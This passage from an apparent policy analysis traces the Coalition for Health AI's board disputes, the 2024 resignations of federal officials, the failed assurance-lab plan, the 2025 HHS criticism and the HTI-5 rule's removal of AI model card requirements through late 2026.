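Pencina's best-known reply was that large technology companies had one of the seven votes on CHAI's board. That was correct, since Horvitz of Microsoft was the only voting director from such a company. He could not have carried a decision alone, so any claim that Microsoft and Google controlled the board was wrong.

The count is a weaker answer to a16z. Yoo's complaint was about the institutions that would run the labs, and employees of Mayo Clinic, Duke, Johns Hopkins and Stanford held four of the seven votes. Those four institutions were among the founding health systems that pledged $1.25 million to CHAI, according to an agreement that Fierce Healthcare obtained. Pencina treated technology companies as the only interested party and left out the health systems, whose employees held the majority.

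Companies could also influence CHAI without a vote on its board. Google had no director, but its executives co-chaired two of CHAI's advisory boards, one for industry and one for patients and communities. CHAI said that these boards had a direct line to its directors and would guide them in setting priorities. Members drafted the technical standards in work groups, where a company with experts to spare could influence the standards a great deal.

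Tazbaz and Tripathi's lack of votes limited what the government could make CHAI do, but not CHAI's influence on them, since an official can absorb an industry's view of a problem without voting. Their seats gave CHAI's directors regular access to two regulators and the prestige of listing them as board members. Determining whether this changed anything the agencies did would require examining their decisions.

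### The resignations

Anderson announced on LinkedIn that both officials had left the board. He thanked them and wrote that CHAI would keep working with its federal partners to define the labs. *Federal officials withdrawal from health AI coalition*, in Becker's Hospital Review, dates the post to July 4, exactly four months after CHAI named the officials.

The two agencies gave different reasons. Tripathi told Fierce Healthcare on July 8 that he had become HHS's chief AI officer and co-chair of its AI task force, and that working formally across the whole department put him in situations that "could present conflicts." He said his departure was no reflection on CHAI. Healthcare Dive describes him as acting chief AI officer.

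His explanation is plausible, because an official responsible for AI across HHS would have had trouble advising both the department on its assurance policy and CHAI on its labs. But the potential for conflict wasn't entirely new, because some CHAI members already had a direct interest in HTI-1.

An FDA spokesperson said that the agency continually evaluates its participation in outside organizations and that "there is no longer a need to engage at that level." The FDA did not mention a conflict or explain what had changed since March. CHAI's work on standards and best practices, which the FDA had given as its reason for taking part, was far from finished.

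In a July newsletter for one of its work groups, CHAI wrote that both representatives had resigned to avoid potential conflicts with HHS's work on AI. This matches what Tripathi said but goes beyond the FDA's explanation of Tazbaz's departure.

Neither agency cited the Republican letter. The argument that it influenced the resignations rests on timing, which Healthcare Dive also noted. The resignations became public 16 days after the lawmakers wrote. In late June, after the letter, the FDA still told Fierce Healthcare that it regularly worked with industry groups, and its website listed six digital health partnerships. By July 8, it no longer needed the board seat. Officials from the two agencies also left together but gave different reasons, which suggests that they coordinated.

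The evidence that the June letter prompted a departure is weaker for Tripathi than for Tazbaz, because the letter went to the FDA and Tripathi's new posts gave him another reason to leave. Four House Republicans later wrote to Tripathi about the labs (Fox, *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*). The June letter probably hastened the FDA's withdrawal, since the seat carried little formal power and had begun to cause trouble in Congress, but no official is on record as saying so.

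### Staff in the work groups

The agencies stayed involved after the resignations. In the same newsletter, CHAI told members that ONC staff were still active in its work groups and that the FDA would continue to provide feedback. CHAI had an interest in reassuring its members, but the FDA also said in its own statement that it would keep contributing to best practices and standards.

This contact may have had more practical effect than the board seats. The work group was testing a checklist of assurance standards against real uses of AI, and members wanted clear, workable interpretations of federal rules. Agency staff could help with both and tell their offices what they heard.

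This work was less visible to the public than the board was. Members discussed opening their meetings but decided instead to publish summaries under the Chatham House rule, which allows people to report what someone said but not who said it. They also planned to ask for public feedback. The arrangement made frank discussion easier, but readers could not tell whether a suggestion came from a hospital, a software company or a federal employee.

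## From the resignations to the break with HHS, July 2024 to December 2026

The plan for assurance labs lasted about half a year after the officials gave up their board seats. HHS leaders promoted the labs until the last days of the Biden administration, while CHAI was still working out who would use them and who would pay for them.

### Palm's announcement

In September 2024, two months after Tazbaz and Tripathi left the board, HHS Deputy Secretary Andrea Palm announced at the Health Datapalooza conference in Washington that the administration would launch a national network of assurance labs. Brian Anderson, CHAI's chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare at the time that he did not know what the announcement meant.

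If that was true, HHS had not coordinated its announcement with the group best known for the idea. Anderson also had a reason to keep his distance, because Republicans had attacked CHAI's ties to the FDA in May and June.

CHAI's own plan was far from ready. At its October summit in Las Vegas, about 80 people from member organizations discussed who the labs' main customers would be, who would pay for testing, and how hospitals with little money would get the results. They also asked how labs would disclose conflicts of interest, a question critics had been raising since March. Meanwhile, Anderson was telling reporters that two labs would be running by the end of the year. He had in mind a network of about 30 across the country, and said at least 32 companies had shown interest in testing models.

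### Four Republicans write to Tripathi

After the November election, House Republicans Dan Crenshaw, Brett Guthrie, Jay Obernolte and Mariannette Miller-Meeks wrote to Tripathi about the labs. HHS had given his office, ONC, more staff, money and responsibility for AI in a July reorganization. Fox reports that they asked what the reorganization was for and questioned ONC's legal authority to create labs that would supplement the FDA's reviews. They wanted ONC to withdraw its support for CHAI's model.

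The question about authority was a good one, because it is hard to see how ONC's certification program for health record software would let it set up labs for models that hospitals buy separately.

The lawmakers also said they were "particularly troubled" by the prospect of fee-based labs made up of companies that compete with one another. Startup investors had already raised a similar objection. But the design was still unsettled, and CHAI's members had spent part of that autumn asking who would pay.

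The letter contained eleven questions, with answers due by December 20. A spokesperson for Tripathi's office told Fox that the office could not comment. It is unclear whether Tripathi replied, and the administration ended a month after the deadline.

### What the HHS plan promised

HHS published its AI strategic plan on January 10, 2025. In a passage on quality assurance quoted by Fierce Healthcare, HHS wrote that it "anticipates the need for a public/private approach" because there would be so many different AI products to evaluate and local conditions matter. It added that it "may consider whether there are areas where rulemaking may be appropriate" to support good governance and oversight of AI, such as "motivating and supporting nationwide public-private approaches to validate AI."

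In that passage, HHS said only that it expected to need private help and might consider writing rules. It did not promise to open or pay for a lab, require anyone to use one, or give CHAI a role. Palm had gone further in September, when she said the administration would launch a network.

Still, the passage connects the labs with possible federal rules, which could have given hospitals or developers a reason to use labs they would otherwise have ignored. HHS also cited the JAMA article that had proposed the network. Tripathi, who co-wrote the article, was by then co-chair of the task force responsible for the plan, so the citation is weak evidence that the idea had gained new supporters at HHS.

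Trump revoked Biden's order ten days later, and with it the instruction to develop an AI assurance policy.

### Why CHAI gave up the labs

Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that the lab plan collapsed near the start of Trump's second term, after a series of conversations with health systems. One was with a hospital he described as among the best resourced in the country. He said it was already spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models and could not afford to do the same for many more.

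CHAI had assumed that doctors and nurses would most want help before their hospital bought a product, but Anderson said they cared more about monitoring products already in use. He now describes the labs as a misstep.

His explanation is plausible, since a hospital that tests a model before buying it still won't know whether the model's performance has declined a year later. The change of government may have mattered too, because it ended the prospect of federal backing. Anderson did not give that as a reason, and he described his early meetings with the new administration as promising.

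In late May 2025, CHAI announced a partnership with BeeKeeper AI, which tests heart failure algorithms from different vendors. The Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai and Morehouse School of Medicine supplied de-identified patient data, and BeeKeeper runs the algorithms on it in a secure environment. This was close to the original idea of an assurance lab. On June 3, Anderson told members at Stanford that "the assurance labs are not dead."

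That same month, CHAI introduced "assurance resource providers," companies that agree to its standards and build CHAI's products into their own. BeeKeeper was one of the five. The others, Signal1, LensAI (now Complira), ALIGNMT AI and Ferrum, mostly help hospitals manage AI they already have. Signal1, for example, can give its customers reports in the format of CHAI's model card. Anderson called the shift a matter of "naming conventions," but a hospital that buys software to monitor its own models does not get an independent test of them.

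The national network of labs never opened, but press reports in October 2025 still credited CHAI with labs. Becker's Hospital Review's *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation* reported two, while Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates* reported labs at Duke, Stanford and Mayo Clinic. These accounts may refer to CHAI's partners or to its members' own labs. Halamka had said in March 2024 that Mayo already had a lab, which tested both commercial algorithms and Mayo's own.

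In February 2026 CHAI changed course again, telling the provider companies to stop calling themselves CHAI-certified. It said it was replacing the scheme with a broader partner program. Other organizations had moved into testing and certification by then. The American Heart Association was developing a lab with the company Dandelion Health to validate models for cardiovascular disease, a smaller version of what CHAI had proposed.

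### The attack of October 2025

CHAI appeared to be on good terms with the Trump administration for most of 2025. Anderson said its leaders met with the transition team days after the election and then met with several HHS agencies, always at the government's request. In July, he attended the White House event where the administration presented its AI Action Plan.

In early October, Deputy HHS Secretary Jim O'Neill told Politico that HHS did not support CHAI. "They don't speak for us," he said, according to Becker's Hospital Review. He and FDA Commissioner Marty Makary then published an op-ed in the *Washington Examiner* accusing CHAI of acting as a "quasi-regulatory" body. They promised that HHS would not let CHAI or any other private group operate as "an implicitly government-backed regulator," and that taxpayers would not have to fund assurance labs. On October 8, HHS Secretary Robert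 F. Kennedy Jr. praised the op-ed on X and warned against letting CHAI "build a regulatory cartel."

CHAI had dropped the national labs months earlier, so part of O'Neill's attack was out of date. He also said startups should not feel compelled to submit their work to competitors, or to people entangled with competitors. That complaint still applied, because CHAI's partners were still offering tests that hospitals could ask a developer to take before a purchase.

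### Checking the op-ed's claims

O'Neill and Makary wrote in their op-ed that CHAI "had Biden appointees on its board" while HHS Secretary Xavier Becerra was planning third-party audits of AI developers. The timing is broadly right, since Tazbaz and Tripathi were on the board from March to July 2024 and Biden had given HHS until late April to develop its AI assurance strategy. But O'Neill and Makary did not mention that Tazbaz and Tripathi could not vote. Both had left the board before Palm announced the network and HHS published its plan.

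"Appointees" fits Tripathi better than Tazbaz. The HHS secretary appoints the National Coordinator by law, and Tripathi took the job under Biden. Tazbaz ran a unit within the FDA's device center, well below the commissioner, and it is unclear whether his post was political or career. Fierce Healthcare reports that both men left HHS with the change of administration, but career officials also leave at such times.

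Fierce Healthcare does not report where either man went next. A job with a CHAI member would raise the question of whose interests he had in mind while in government, but it would not show that he had favored CHAI.

The op-ed's claim that CHAI was "designated as a top candidate" to carry out the audits has less support. Anderson said he did not understand Palm's announcement, and HHS did not name CHAI in the plan's passage on quality assurance, although the JAMA article and the officials' involvement made CHAI an obvious candidate.

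CHAI could not approve a product, block one or fine anyone, so O'Neill and Makary were wrong to write that Biden's HHS "gave CHAI and its Big Tech backers the power to regulate." They could fairly have criticized a system HHS had considered, in which private labs might have had real influence over which products hospitals bought.

### CHAI's reply and the members it lost

Anderson wrote to CHAI's members that the coalition "has no regulatory mission or role" and said he would contact O'Neill's office to learn more about its concerns. He also said CHAI's strategy was in line with Trump's AI Action Plan and with Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, a bill to ease restrictions on testing AI.

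He was more open about influence with Gizmodo, saying that government decides on regulation and CHAI adapts, but "we want ideally to inform our regulators and our policymakers." Advising a regulator is different from being one, so this is not a contradiction, but CHAI did want a say in policy. Earlier that year it had hired a former aide to Republican Senator Mike Crapo as a lobbyist.

Anderson responded to the charge that CHAI was a cartel. He said that 700 of its 3,000 members were startups and that they joined to get to know their customers. This partly supports O'Neill's complaint, because a startup may feel it has to join if the hospitals it hopes to sell to are members, even though membership is voluntary. But O'Neill's evidence was weak, because he was passing on concerns he had heard from people in the industry.

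Microsoft and Amazon, both founding partners, left CHAI after the attack. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft also gave up his board seat. Fierce Healthcare links the departures to the op-ed but gives no explanation from either company. The timing makes the link likely.

Anderson said CHAI lost no health care providers and had since gained several, including Emory and University of Virginia Health. The departures therefore made CHAI more of a providers' organization, which weakened the complaint about big technology companies but not the one about large health systems.

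### HTI-5 and the end of the federal model card

ONC published its HTI-5 proposal on December 29, 2025, less than three months after the op-ed. The proposal would remove HTI-1's disclosure requirements for predictive models, although O'Neill had told Politico that the administration supported transparency efforts that help buyers of AI make better decisions.

ONC took comments until February 27, 2026, and released the final rule on October 26. GAO, Congress's audit agency, states in its report *Department of Health and Human Services* that the rule was published on October 28 and that its main effective date is December 28. HTI-1's AI requirements therefore remain in force in early December 2026 and have about three weeks left.

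*HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that ONC retreated on much of the proposal. ONC did not retreat on AI, and *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) describes a complete removal of the model card and risk management requirements for predictive tools.

| | Proposed, December 2025 | Final, October 2026 |
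|---|---|---|
| **Certification criteria removed** | 34 of 60 | 14 of 60 |
| **Criteria revised** | 7 | 7 |
| **Criteria left alone** | 19 | 39 |
| **AI model card requirements** | Remove completely | Removed completely |

The law firm Reed Smith says that ONC justified the proposal by citing a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarizes ONC's reasons in the final rule, which were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. ONC also said that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

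A large majority of the public comments on the model cards opposed removing them, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some commenters pointed out that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who choose and oversee software, so it mattered little that clinicians seldom looked at them. That is a strong objection. ONC's argument about the FDA is also incomplete, because many of the tools HTI-1 covered are not medical devices.

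It is unclear whether CHAI commented on the proposal, although it had a direct interest in the outcome. Vendors are about to lose one reason to use CHAI's model card, compliance with HTI-1. Hospitals that still want the information will have to ask for it in their contracts, and they can use the card as a ready-made form. HTI-5 could therefore make the card more or less useful, depending on whether hospitals insist on disclosure once the government stops requiring it.

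Treating HTI-5 as part of the campaign against CHAI would be a mistake, even though HHS was behind both. ONC's stated reasons for the rule do not concern CHAI, and the rule also cut requirements unrelated to AI.

### CHAI and government in late 2026

Some of CHAI's federal contacts continued after the op-ed. In October 2025, Anderson told Gizmodo that technical staff from HHS agencies such as the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services had been taking part in CHAI's work. CHAI had also recently announced a collaboration with NIST, and it met regularly with Republican senators Crapo, Cruz, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Anderson worried that the attack would damage these relationships.

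In February 2026, the press reported that O'Neill, one of CHAI's harshest critics at HHS, had left the department. In an interview that month, Anderson praised several of the administration's health officials, including Tom Keane, the head of ONC. Eight months later, Keane's office finalized the removal of the model card requirements.

In June 2026, HHS officials reported on the responses to a broad request for information about AI. Olsen (2026) writes in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* that the health care sector wanted the department's help with evaluating AI tools and governing their use. CHAI was founded to meet that same need, but HHS had rejected its approach and had not yet offered one of its own.

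CHAI has meanwhile turned to work that does not need HHS's approval. It has issued guidance on AI with its partner the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals. If the commission ever makes the guidance a condition of accreditation, that could give CHAI more influence over hospitals than the labs would have. In July 2026 CHAI started a program to help public health agencies evaluate and adopt generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI* (2026). In August it set up a work group on the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced AI models. The group will produce playbooks for health care organizations, according to Hughes's *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks* (2026).

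State governments have become more important to this work as federal regulation has stalled. Several are setting up sandboxes, programs in which companies can try out health care AI under state supervision. In *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, an interview published on December 2, Anderson says the industry's biggest obstacle is a lack of proof that the tools work, rather than policy (Hughes, 2026). The sandboxes could supply some of that proof, as the labs were meant to, but under state control. Their future depends partly on the federal government, because Trump has signed an executive order that seeks to override state AI laws in favor of a national framework.
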